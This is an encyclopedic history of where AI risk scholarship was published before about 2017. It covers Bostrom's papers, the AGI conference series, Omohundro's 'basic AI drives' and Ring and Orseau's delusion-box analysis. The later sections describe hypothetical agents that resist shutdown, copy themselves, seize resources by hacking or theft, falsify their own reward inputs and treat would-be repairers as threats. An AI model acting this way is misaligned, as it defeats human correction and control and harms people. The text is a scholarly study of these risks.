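# Academic venues that published AI risk writing before the deep-learning turn

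## What counted as AI risk writing, and what an academic venue offered it

AI risk writing is scholarly work on large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Between about 1998 and 2017 it appeared in futures and philosophy journals, in edited books, at small conferences and in workshops attached to larger ones. It was mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, neither of which existed yet. AGI is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do, and superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the human level in nearly all fields.

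Novels and popular books about dangerous machines fall outside the category, however much they shaped the debate, because they were not written for scholars. Most of machine ethics, the academic field that studies how to make machines behave ethically, also falls outside it, including papers on questions such as how a care robot should treat a patient who refuses medicine. A paper on whether moral rules could restrain a superintelligence belongs to both machine ethics and AI risk writing. Some works fit the category only in part. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), asks how people might steer the arrival of superintelligence towards a good outcome, but also whether a person could survive being copied into a computer, which is a question in the philosophy of mind.

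### Good's intelligence explosion

Much of this writing goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and inferred that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

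The argument is short and leaves much unstated. Chalmers, who later set it out in numbered premises, noted that the sequence continues only if each machine does what it is capable of. A nuclear war or a decision to stop could break it. The argument also assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligence. Uziel Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, his preface to a journal issue on Chalmers's article, wrote that the last step to superintelligence rests on this assumption. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress may slow instead of exploding.

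Good wrote, in his most famous sentence, that the machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition makes the passage about risk rather than only a forecast. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI, observed that writers usually leave the condition out, and both Chalmers and Awret ended their quotations just before it. Vincent Müller (2014) kept it in his editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence*. Good himself became less hopeful over time. Barrat found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would leave people unable to prevent the machines from taking over.

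Good's argument appeared in *Advances in Computers*, a series of edited volumes. The chapter's table of contents gives about four of its nearly sixty pages to the section on ultraintelligent machines and their value. Most of the rest concerns how brains and machines might represent meaning and recall information, so a reader in 1965 could easily have taken the chapter for brain theory. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), published in an environmental studies journal, Good suggested that people start an association to deal with the dangers.

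### Why the discussion moved outside universities

Few academics followed Good. According to Chalmers, Good's colleagues largely failed to appreciate the 1965 article, and later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and media, and at workshops organised by the independent Singularity Institute. Chalmers suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off, but he cited no survey or citation count to support this. He named as exceptions Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Hans Moravec, who had all written on the subject from academic posts, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

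The vocabulary probably made matters worse. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a much wider public with a popular book in 2005. Chalmers explained that people used it loosely for any rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences, and very strictly for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. He reserved it for Good's intelligence explosion. By 2014 Müller judged the word "pretty much discredited in academic circles", apart from Chalmers's article and the debate around it. Müller had helped to organise an academic conference on AGI risk, and only one of the papers submitted to it had the word in its title or subtitle. That is evidence of how authors thought they had to present themselves to referees, though not of how referees would have treated the word.

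### The two institutes behind much of the writing

An organisation roughly like the one Good had proposed appeared in 2000, though it began with a different purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, which has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The goal later changed. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the institute's case, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues gave its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

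The Singularity Institute was a non-profit independent of any university, so its researchers could not earn tenure, the permanent post that a university grants after examining a scholar's publications. They could post a paper on the institute's website the day they finished it. A refereed article took them months of work and brought mainly the attention of academics, and they came to disagree openly about whether that was worth the effort.

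At Oxford the incentives were the opposite. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) there in 2005, initially for three years, with money from the technology author James Martin. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, its main history, is by one of its researchers, Anders Sandberg (2024), who warned that his account would be neither unbiased nor complete. He described a group with people from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. But FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, and Sandberg recalled that senior appointments from any other home discipline were nearly impossible to arrange.

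For its first few years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt strongly constrained to write papers that were "academically legible". Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels. Grants tied the staff to topics they thought less important, and human enhancement took up much of their time. FHI staff therefore needed publications that a philosophy faculty would recognise, whereas the Singularity Institute's staff could treat academic publication as optional. AI became a main subject at FHI only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, and found that the chapter on AI was outgrowing the rest. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers.

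### Types of venue

Academic venues differ in who chooses the papers and how much a scholar gains from being chosen. The figures below are typical ranges, and individual venues differ widely from them.

| Type of publication | Who selects it | How strictly | Usual time | Prestige |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | The journal's editors, on the advice of outside referees | Very strictly at leading journals | Several months to two years | Highest in philosophy; in computer science usually below a main conference |
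| Article in a special issue | A guest editor, often with referees | Varies; invited pieces may get lighter review | One to two years from call to print | Close to the journal's own, with some discount |
| Chapter in an edited book | The book's editors, who often invite the authors | Usually lightly | One to three years | Modest; depends on the publisher |
| Conference paper | A programme committee and its reviewers | Very strictly at leading conferences | Three to six months | Highest in computer science at the leading conferences; low in philosophy |
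| Workshop paper | The workshop's organisers and a small committee | Lightly | One to three months | Low in both fields |

Journal editors had difficulty finding referees for AI risk papers, since few people had published on the subject and a specialist in a neighbouring one might reject the premise before reaching the argument. Referees can also ask for several rounds of revision, which delay publication but often improve the paper.

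A special issue, which covers one theme, avoids part of the difficulty because the guest editor already cares about the theme. Awret and Chalmers agreed to produce one for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* at a conference party in 2010. They planned to solicit commentaries on Chalmers's article from philosophers, AI researchers, futurists, science fiction writers and others. They received enough invited and submitted pieces to fill two issues, the first of which appeared in 2012.

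Selection could also be much stricter than that. For the issue that Müller edited, published in 2014, authors first submitted to a December 2012 conference in Oxford. The organisers received 39 papers and accepted 11 after double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. These papers and two keynote talks made 13 candidates for the journal. Nine arrived in time and passed a further review by Müller. The label "special issue" on a list of publications therefore does not show whether the papers were invited commentaries or had been selected by double-blind review.

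Book editors have the most freedom, because they can commission a chapter on a subject that no referee would have suggested. But chapters reach fewer readers, since they may appear in an expensive volume alongside others on unrelated topics, as Good's did.

Conferences and workshops run on fixed dates, so authors submit complete papers by a deadline, reviewers decide within weeks, and there is little room for revision. A conference's standing depends on how many strong papers compete for its places, so a small new conference can follow the same procedure and print its proceedings but still have little standing. A workshop is a smaller event, often lasting a day, attached to a main conference. Workshop organisers tend to accept unfinished or speculative work, and many workshops publish no formal proceedings, so authors can submit a fuller version elsewhere.

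### Why computer scientists and philosophers rank venues differently

Computer scientists rank their main conferences above most journals, largely because conferences publish faster. Methods and hardware change quickly, and a result that waits two years in a journal's queue may be out of date when it appears. The leading conferences review full papers and reject most of them, so acceptance became the mark of quality that hiring committees look for. Journals in the field often publish longer versions of papers already presented at conferences.

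Philosophical arguments go out of date more slowly, and philosophers generally use conferences to try out drafts. Organisers may choose speakers from an abstract or invite them, and often publish no proceedings. Academic posts depend on refereed journal articles and, for established scholars, books. FHI's early output fits this pattern. For November 2005 to July 2007, Sandberg counted 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books, with no separate category for conference papers.

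It was hard for an author writing about AI risk to earn full credit with both philosophers and AI researchers. A paper in a philosophy journal reached few AI researchers, and a workshop paper at an AI conference did little to help a philosopher get a job. Sandberg recalled that AI practitioners doubted that AI safety involved any real science, and that FHI members responded by regularly attending AI conferences and publishing there.

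That effort was part of the deep-learning turn, when, around 2015 to 2017, researchers began to pose AI safety questions as problems about trained neural networks and to publish the answers in machine learning venues. The dates are approximate because work on neural networks had been advancing rapidly for several years and older styles of paper continued alongside the new one. Sandberg's references show part of the move towards mainstream AI venues. They include a 2015 workshop paper on machines that accept correction and a 2016 paper, from the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, on machines that people can safely interrupt.

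### Four tests of a lasting home

A field has a lasting home when its researchers know where to send their next paper and expect the right people to read it. Four tests help to decide whether a venue offered that:

- Did its editors or organisers call for papers on the subject repeatedly, so that an author could plan for the next round?
- Did the reviewers know the subject well enough to separate a new result from a familiar one?
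- Did readers build on the work by correcting it, extending it or using its results?
- Did publication there count towards a career?

A venue can pass some of these tests and fail others. A special issue may have an expert editor but never recur, and a conference may call for papers every year but do nothing for an author's prospects. Citations are only a rough guide to the third test. For example, many authors cite Good for the phrase "intelligence explosion" without building on his argument.

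Early authors in the field often worked out of conviction, but whether they could stay in it depended on career credit. Sandberg noted that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a known track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these. Its staff worked on two- or three-year contracts, and he estimated that only about 30 per cent were offered an extension. Most of the others would have had to show their publications to an employer who might never have heard of the subject.

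## The first papers and chapters, 1998 to 2008

Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known early papers on AI risk. They appeared in outlets of very different standing: a futures journal, an online journal he had helped found, a conference volume and an established ethics journal. Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed two chapters to a book Bostrom co-edited in 2008.

### A forecast in a futures journal

Bostrom (1998) gave reasons to expect superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, published in the second volume of the *International Journal of Futures Studies*. Researchers in futures studies routinely make long-range forecasts, so the subject needed less defence there than in a philosophy journal.

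Bostrom began by estimating the computing power of the brain. It has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, of perhaps five bits each. These figures multiply to roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he treated as an upper bound. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated only 10¹⁴ for the whole brain, by comparing the retina with computer programs that detect edges in images. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. For the software, Bostrom expected neuroscientists to work out the brain's basic learning principles in about fifteen years, which he called a wild guess.

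Only a small part of the article discusses danger. Bostrom accepted that superintelligence might threaten human survival, and he said it was contentious whether programmers could guarantee that it would be harmless. He predicted that people motivated by profit, curiosity or ideology would probably build it even without a guarantee, despite any attempt at a ban. He did not propose a way to make it safe.

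The lower hardware forecast came true on time, when an IBM supercomputer passed Moravec's figure by 2005. But in a postscript that year, Bostrom noted that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough. In 2008 he added that he put the chance of superintelligence arriving by 2033 at less than 50 per cent. The philosophy journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* reprinted the article in 2006.

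*Futures*, a more established journal, published a shorter forecast in 2003. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) argued that human-level machine intelligence might well appear within half a century and that philosophers should start thinking about the consequences. The six-page article, which has a copyright date of 2000, was printed with commentaries, to which Bostrom replied.

### A journal with transhumanist origins

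Transhumanists favour using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan far beyond their present limits. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the *Journal of Transhumanism* in early 1998, according to its *Journal History*. The World Transhumanist Association published it online. The journal is now called the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*.

The journal used peer review from early on. In *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism*, Robin Hanson (1998) asked readers of a mailing list to volunteer as referees and to send a paragraph about their relevant degrees, publications or projects. He had just taken over from Bostrom as chief editor, and the journal had published two articles. The slowest evaluation so far had taken three weeks, far less than authors usually wait at a journal.

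Mark Walker, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, became editor of the *Journal of Transhumanism* in spring 2001. Walker (2001), in *Ruminations on the Journal of Transhumanism*, defined its intended readers as academics, scientists and technologists who wanted to think seriously about transhumanist issues. In July he announced that its new name was the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Walker (2001), in *Re: Journal of Evolution and Technology*, admitted that the motive was public relations. He wished for a synonym for "transhumanism" that sounded less "new-agey", and Yudkowsky (2001), by then at the Singularity Institute, replied with suggestions that included "Recursively self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The journal's own history dates the renaming to 2004, when the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies took over as publisher, but Walker's messages show that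 it happened in 2001.

The circle of authors was small. The Journal of Evolution and Technology lists eighteen papers for March 1998 to October 2003, on subjects such as cryonics, cloning and nanotechnology. Five of them are by people who edited the journal at some point. The journal gives its historical acceptance rate as roughly 20 per cent. Russell Blackford, then its editor, wrote in *Transhumanism and The Journal of Evolution and Technology* (2014) that its peer review differed from that of well-established journals in accepting work that others might find too radical or speculative.

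### *Existential Risks*

The journal published Bostrom's *Existential Risks* in March 2002, when he was in Yale's philosophy department. He had presented an earlier version in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he then asked the institute's readers for comments and wondered whether the draft could become one of its white papers.

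Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such outcomes into four groups. A "bang" is a sudden extinction, and a "crunch" is a permanent halt to human development while people live on. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what would be desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation arises but slowly loses what people value.

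"Badly programmed superintelligence" comes fourth in Bostrom's rough ranking of bangs by probability, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation people might be living in. In his example, programmers ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The mistake is to treat a means, here more computing power, as an end. For a fuller analysis, Bostrom refers readers to a web text by Yudkowsky on Friendly AI, meaning AI designed to have goals that are good for people. His shrieks include a scenario in which a small group in control of the first superintelligence could impose its own values on everyone.

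Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, though he called this a subjective opinion. He set no date and gave no separate figure for AI, so it can't be read as his estimate of the danger from AI. His advice on AI was more favourable than the scenarios suggest. He recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and he put superintelligence among those to speed up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help them with other risks, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

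Bostrom thanked several anonymous referees, which supports the journal's account of its review. He also thanked Hanson and Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, so some of the paper's first critics already took the subject seriously. In "Endgame Philosophy," a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, the humanities scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods later objected that the paper's definition sets the bar needlessly high and gives less weight to historical events of mass violence. Their complaint has some force, because Bostrom described the worst catastrophes of the past as mere ripples in the long history of life, though he also wrote that a disaster from which humanity can recover may still be extremely horrible.

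### The paperclip example

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003) is devoted entirely to AI. It takes up six pages of a conference volume on decision making in humans and machines, which Iva Smit and colleagues edited for the International Institute for Advanced Studies in Systems Research and Cybernetics. The volume suited a paper about both ethics and computing, but conference volumes of this kind carried little weight with philosophers. Bostrom also put a slightly revised version on his website.

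Nick Bostrom argued that superintelligence would differ in kind from earlier technologies because it would quickly invent most other foreseeable technologies, including weapons that might disarm a nuclear power. He also argued that its motives need not resemble human ones, an idea he later developed into the orthogonality thesis. As an example, he described a superintelligence that turns first the Earth and then parts of space into factories because its highest goal is to make paperclips.

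Bostrom also saw a reason for hope: a superintelligence with a friendly highest goal would not choose to replace it, because doing so would make that goal less likely to be achieved. The builders' first choice of goal would therefore matter more than any later correction. This argument assumes that the machine has a stable highest goal, which a system with several conflicting drives might not have.

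### *Astronomical Waste* in an ethics journal

*Utilitas* was a much more conventional place to publish. It is a quarterly, peer-reviewed journal from Cambridge University Press about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. According to its *About this journal* page, its readers include moral philosophers, economists, and political and legal theorists. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) took up seven pages of the November issue. The January 2009 date on the publisher's page is when the paper was released online.

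Bostrom asked how much well-being is lost for each moment that people delay settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. He made one estimate for minds running on computers and a more cautious one for biological humans:

| Step | Minds on computers | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars available | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| Population that each star can support | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
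| Total population at one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | about 10¹⁴ |

The figure of 10²⁵ is the computing power that engineers might draw from one star, 10⁴² operations per second, divided by Bostrom's 1998 estimate of 10¹⁷ for a brain. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses one full population. Dividing by the roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds in a century gives the last row, which Bostrom rounded up, to a hundred trillion potential lives per second even in the cautious estimate.

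Bostrom concluded in the paper's abstract that utilitarians ought to maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If settlements could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose one part in a hundred million of the total value, but an existential disaster would lose all of it. Lowering the probability of disaster by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of about ten million years.

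An ethics journal could accept this argument because it is about what utilitarianism implies and needs no forecast about AI. It assumes that possible future lives count as much as present ones, that well-being in the distant future keeps its full value, and that settlement on this scale is possible. The biological estimate doesn't even assume that a computer could support a conscious mind. A referee who found the conclusion absurd could still recommend the paper as a reason to reject the kind of utilitarianism that leads to it. Bostrom also considered utilitarians who care only about people who already exist. They have more reason to want faster technological progress, since new technology could greatly extend those people's lives if it arrived in time.

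Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* does not show that AI is the risk to reduce, or that anyone knows how to reduce it. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, later writers often use the title phrase to mean the loss from extinction, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

*Utilitas* published the case for reducing existential risk, but the scenarios about AI appeared in a journal that few of its readers are likely to have read. Bostrom had first imagined *Existential Risks* as a white paper, so its publication there does not imply that an established journal had rejected it.

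### The 2005 symposium on machine ethics

In November 2005, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scholarly society for AI in the United States, held a Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics in Arlington, Virginia. The fall symposia are small meetings on single themes. The computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen organised this one, and the AAAI published the papers as a technical report.

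The organisers presented two programs that advised on moral choices. One added up the pleasure and displeasure that each action would cause, and the other weighed duties against each other. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed that a robot should act only when it could prove in a formal logic that the action was permissible. Susan Anderson rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a basis for machine ethics, partly because they make slaves of intelligent robots.

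These papers are about which rules a machine should follow, taking its abilities as given. None is about catastrophic risk, whereas Bostrom was concerned about a machine so powerful that one mistake in its goals could not be corrected. The symposium did show that the AAAI would host work on ethics.

### *Global Catastrophic Risks*

Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. Its editors were Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who had commented on *Existential Risks* and written for the same journal. The book was aimed at scholars, policymakers and general readers, and it covers dangers such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, so AI appeared beside subjects with established experts. Academic presses usually have a book reviewed as a whole, and the editors' freedom to choose authors helped Yudkowsky, who had no university post or degree.

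Yudkowsky's first chapter, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgement of Global Risks*, applies psychological findings to how people think about disasters. In one experiment he described, separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people's concern barely grows when the number of victims rises a hundredfold, their feelings are a poor guide to a risk that could kill everyone.

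His second chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, begins by describing the mistake of imagining AI minds as human ones. People predict each other by asking what they would do themselves, which works because all humans share nearly the same brain design, but an AI need not share it. Yudkowsky described a vast space of possible minds in which humanity occupies a tiny region. A general claim that AIs will be kind, or that they will rebel, therefore has little support, because an AI's behaviour depends on its particular design. He also warned against inferring what an AI will do from what it could do, since how it uses its power depends on its goals.

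An AI that is indifferent to people could still kill them to use their atoms for something else. Yudkowsky distinguished two ways well-meaning builders might produce such an AI. They might choose a goal that turns out to be bad even when the machine achieves it, or fail to give the machine the goal they intended. To illustrate the second, he discussed a proposal to train AI to value human happiness by showing it smiling faces. A powerful system might learn to value the faces themselves and fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles.

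Yudkowsky argued that there could be little time to correct such errors. An AI that improves its own design may advance slowly while each improvement leads to less than one more on average, then very quickly once it leads to more than one. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows rapidly after crossing a similar threshold. The comparison illustrates how a sudden jump could follow slow progress, but he had no measurements of how much one improvement in AI helps with the next. He concluded that researchers should work on Friendly AI well before anyone could build a dangerous system.

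## The Artificial General Intelligence conferences, 2008 to 2016

Researchers who wanted to build AGI started a conference series in 2008, the year Yudkowsky's two chapters came out. Its main founders were Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University. The series grew out of a workshop Goertzel organised near Washington in 2006, and the first conference took place at the University of Memphis in March 2008.

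In a notice for the fifth conference, listed on the events site PhilEvents as *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* (2012), the organisers wrote that AI researchers had largely given up on the original goal of building thinking machines. Because general intelligence had proved so difficult, they said, most of the field had worked for decades on "narrow AI", meaning systems for specific, tightly limited tasks. They called theirs the only major conference series devoted wholly to AI with general intelligence at the human level and beyond, and said they wanted to speed up progress towards it. An author writing about the dangers of AGI did not have to convince this audience that AGI was possible, but most of the audience had come to help build it.

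### Publication and review

IOS Press published the first proceedings, and Atlantis Press published the next two volumes. Springer published those from 2011 onwards, in a lecture-notes series that many established computer science conferences also use. A programme committee chose the papers. According to the publisher's description, the 2011 volume, which includes Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011), has 28 full papers and 26 short ones, chosen from 103 submissions. The committee therefore accepted just over half of the submissions, but only 27 per cent as full papers.

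The same community founded the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in 2009, with Wang as its chief editor. The journal gave authors a refereed outlet for work too long for a conference paper. One of its first safety papers was a 24-page article by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published in 2012.

Papers on safety or goals made up a small part of the conference programme. For 2012, PhilEvents lists 38 contributed papers. Three of them (8 per cent) have titles showing that their main subject is either preventing harm from AI or how an artificial agent manages its goals: Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* and *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, and Wang's *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*. Three more are borderline. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* is about agents whose environment can alter their memories, another paper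 by Orseau is about agents that are physically part of their environment, and one by Daniel Dewey is about decision theory. Including them would raise the share to 16 per cent. By comparison, 16 of the 38 papers were in sessions on cognitive architectures and models, which are designs for a whole artificial mind.

At least three of the 54 papers from 2011 pass the same test. These counts cover only two of the nine years, and counting by title misses papers that discuss safety only in passing. Still, notable papers on the subject appeared in 2008, 2011, 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2016.

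### Omohundro's drives

The best-known of these papers is *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had founded the company Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto. Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully. He presented the paper after the main Memphis conference, at a workshop on the sociocultural, ethical and futurological implications of AI, and it appears in the main proceedings (pp. 483–492).

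Omohundro used "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The word does not imply that a machine has feelings. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his ten-minute presentation, he predicted that without careful design the robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He considered a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever its internal design.

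The argument for self-protection takes the fewest steps. A chess robot cannot play once it is switched off, so any action that leads to its being switched off scores badly by its own standard, and it will choose actions that prevent this. The argument assumes that the robot can foresee being switched off, that it has some way to prevent it, and that its goal extends into the future. It also assumes that the robot's survival makes a difference to the goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement on the Self-Aware Systems website, discusses a case in which survival matters less because many copies of the same system are running. Each copy would still usually protect itself, since it could be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

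Bostrom had already used goal preservation in 2003 to argue that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. Omohundro's example was an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. An agent that foresees such a change and judges the future by its present goal will try to prevent the change. Omohundro thought the agent would also write its goal down explicitly, because otherwise later versions might not serve it.

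Omohundro expected the written goal to take the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent to try to maximise the expected value of that number. He relied on a theorem from economics showing that, under certain conditions, an agent can lose resources for nothing if it does not act as though it were maximising some expected utility. He described a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each move costs $100, one circuit leaves the traveller back at the start and $300 poorer. Competitors exploit such inconsistencies in people and animals, so markets and evolution remove some of them. A machine that can redesign itself could look for all of them in advance. This step assumes that the machine can find its inconsistencies and that removing them would use fewer resources than leaving them in place.

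The last step is that resources such as space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. The chess robot could use more computing power, or money for books and tutors. It would do best to acquire resources early, because it could then use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them first. This assumes that extra resources keep improving the result enough to justify obtaining them, and that the goal gives no weight to the people who already own them. The restatement mentions breaking into computers and robbing banks as ways the robot might get what it needs.

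Omohundro gave three exceptions to goal preservation. Someone could build an agent whose utility depends on the form of its own stored utility function, though there would be little reason to. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. And an agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge and show the change to its opponent, because a credible threat can deter an attack. He credited the last case to Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher.

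Bostrom later gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the general idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because those are useful for nearly any final goal. Omohundro ended his talk by asking designers to build human values into their systems along with intelligence, and did not conclude that AI was bound to be harmful.

### Why AIXI became a common language

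Omohundro argued in ordinary language, but proving something about an agent's goals requires an exact definition of an agent. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, provided one. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who later worked at the Australian National University, introduced AIXI in 2000.

AIXI interacts with its environment in turns, choosing an action and then receiving an observation and a reward. The environment is unknown, so AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and discards any that later predict an observation wrongly. A program that is *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. If a 10-bit program and a 12-bit program both fit the evidence, the shorter one gets four times the weight.

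AIXI then chooses the action that leads to the highest expected total reward. In the more general form that Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, adapted from Hutter, an agent works out two values:

value of an action = Σ (probability of each observation × value of the history that results)

value of a history = weight × utility of that history + value of the best next action

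The second line refers back to the first, so the agent looks ahead through every possible sequence of observations and its own best responses. The weight determines how much each future moment matters. For AIXI, utility is the latest reward.

No real computer could run AIXI, because it would have to check an unlimited number of programs. Ring and Orseau wrote that incomputable agents are still useful for studying the limits of computable ones, because only an incomputable agent is certain to find the best strategy. If an ideal agent does something its designers would hate, the cause can't be too little data or a bad planning method.

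AIXI also let theorists change one part of the agent at a time. They could replace the rewards with another utility function, keep the learning method, and work out how the agent's behavior would change. The model assumes that the agent is outside its environment and connected to it only through actions and observations, but a real machine is part of the world and can tamper with its own sensors, memory and code. Most of the technical safety papers at the AGI conferences began by dropping some part of this assumption.

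Many people at the conferences already knew the notation. AGI-12 had a whole session on AIXI and related models of intelligence, with six papers.

### The delusion box

By 2011, Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward signal, according to the *Delusion Box* entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. That year, Mark Ring of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA and Laurent Orseau of AgroParisTech in Paris asked which other kinds of agent would do something similar.

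They placed a device, the delusion box, between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a small program for the box. The program can pass observations through unchanged or replace them with anything the agent likes. The agents all learn in the same way as AIXI, but they value different things:

| Agent | What it values | Does it falsify its inputs? |
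|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal that is part of its observations | Yes: it sets the signal to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a set goal, preferably soon | Yes: it shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes: it shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many theories of its environment as possible | Not consistently: false data cannot teach it about the world beyond the box |

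The result depends on how sure the agent is that the box exists. A reinforcement-learning agent that expects an average reward of *r* from honest work will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner. With rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold is two-thirds for an honest average of 0.5 and about 91 per cent for an average of 0.9. The goal-seeking agent can have a much lower threshold, because it halves the value of success with each step it has to wait. If faking the right observations takes 3 steps and reaching the goal honestly takes 8, a probability above 2³⁻⁸, or about 3 per cent, is enough.

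The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it can already predict any observation it writes itself, and so learns nothing from it. The same predictability attracts the prediction-seeking agent. Ring and Orseau argued this for a version of the knowledge-seeking agent that already knows the true environment, and expected the learning version to behave similarly. They called their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and gave proofs only where they could.

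An agent that deceives itself could still be dangerous. In the second half of the paper, the environment can rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, the environment could turn the reinforcement-learning agent into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and never earns a reward. The agent gets the maximum reward from the box as long as its code stays intact, so it has the same best strategy as an agent whose only goal is survival. Ring and Orseau thought a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box. It could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and people who wanted to repair it could easily count as a threat.

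They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for AGI. This conclusion follows only if the aim is an agent that does what its formula specifies. An agent that seeks knowledge about every part of its environment has no particular reason to leave people unharmed while it investigates them, and Omohundro's argument about resources also applies to it.

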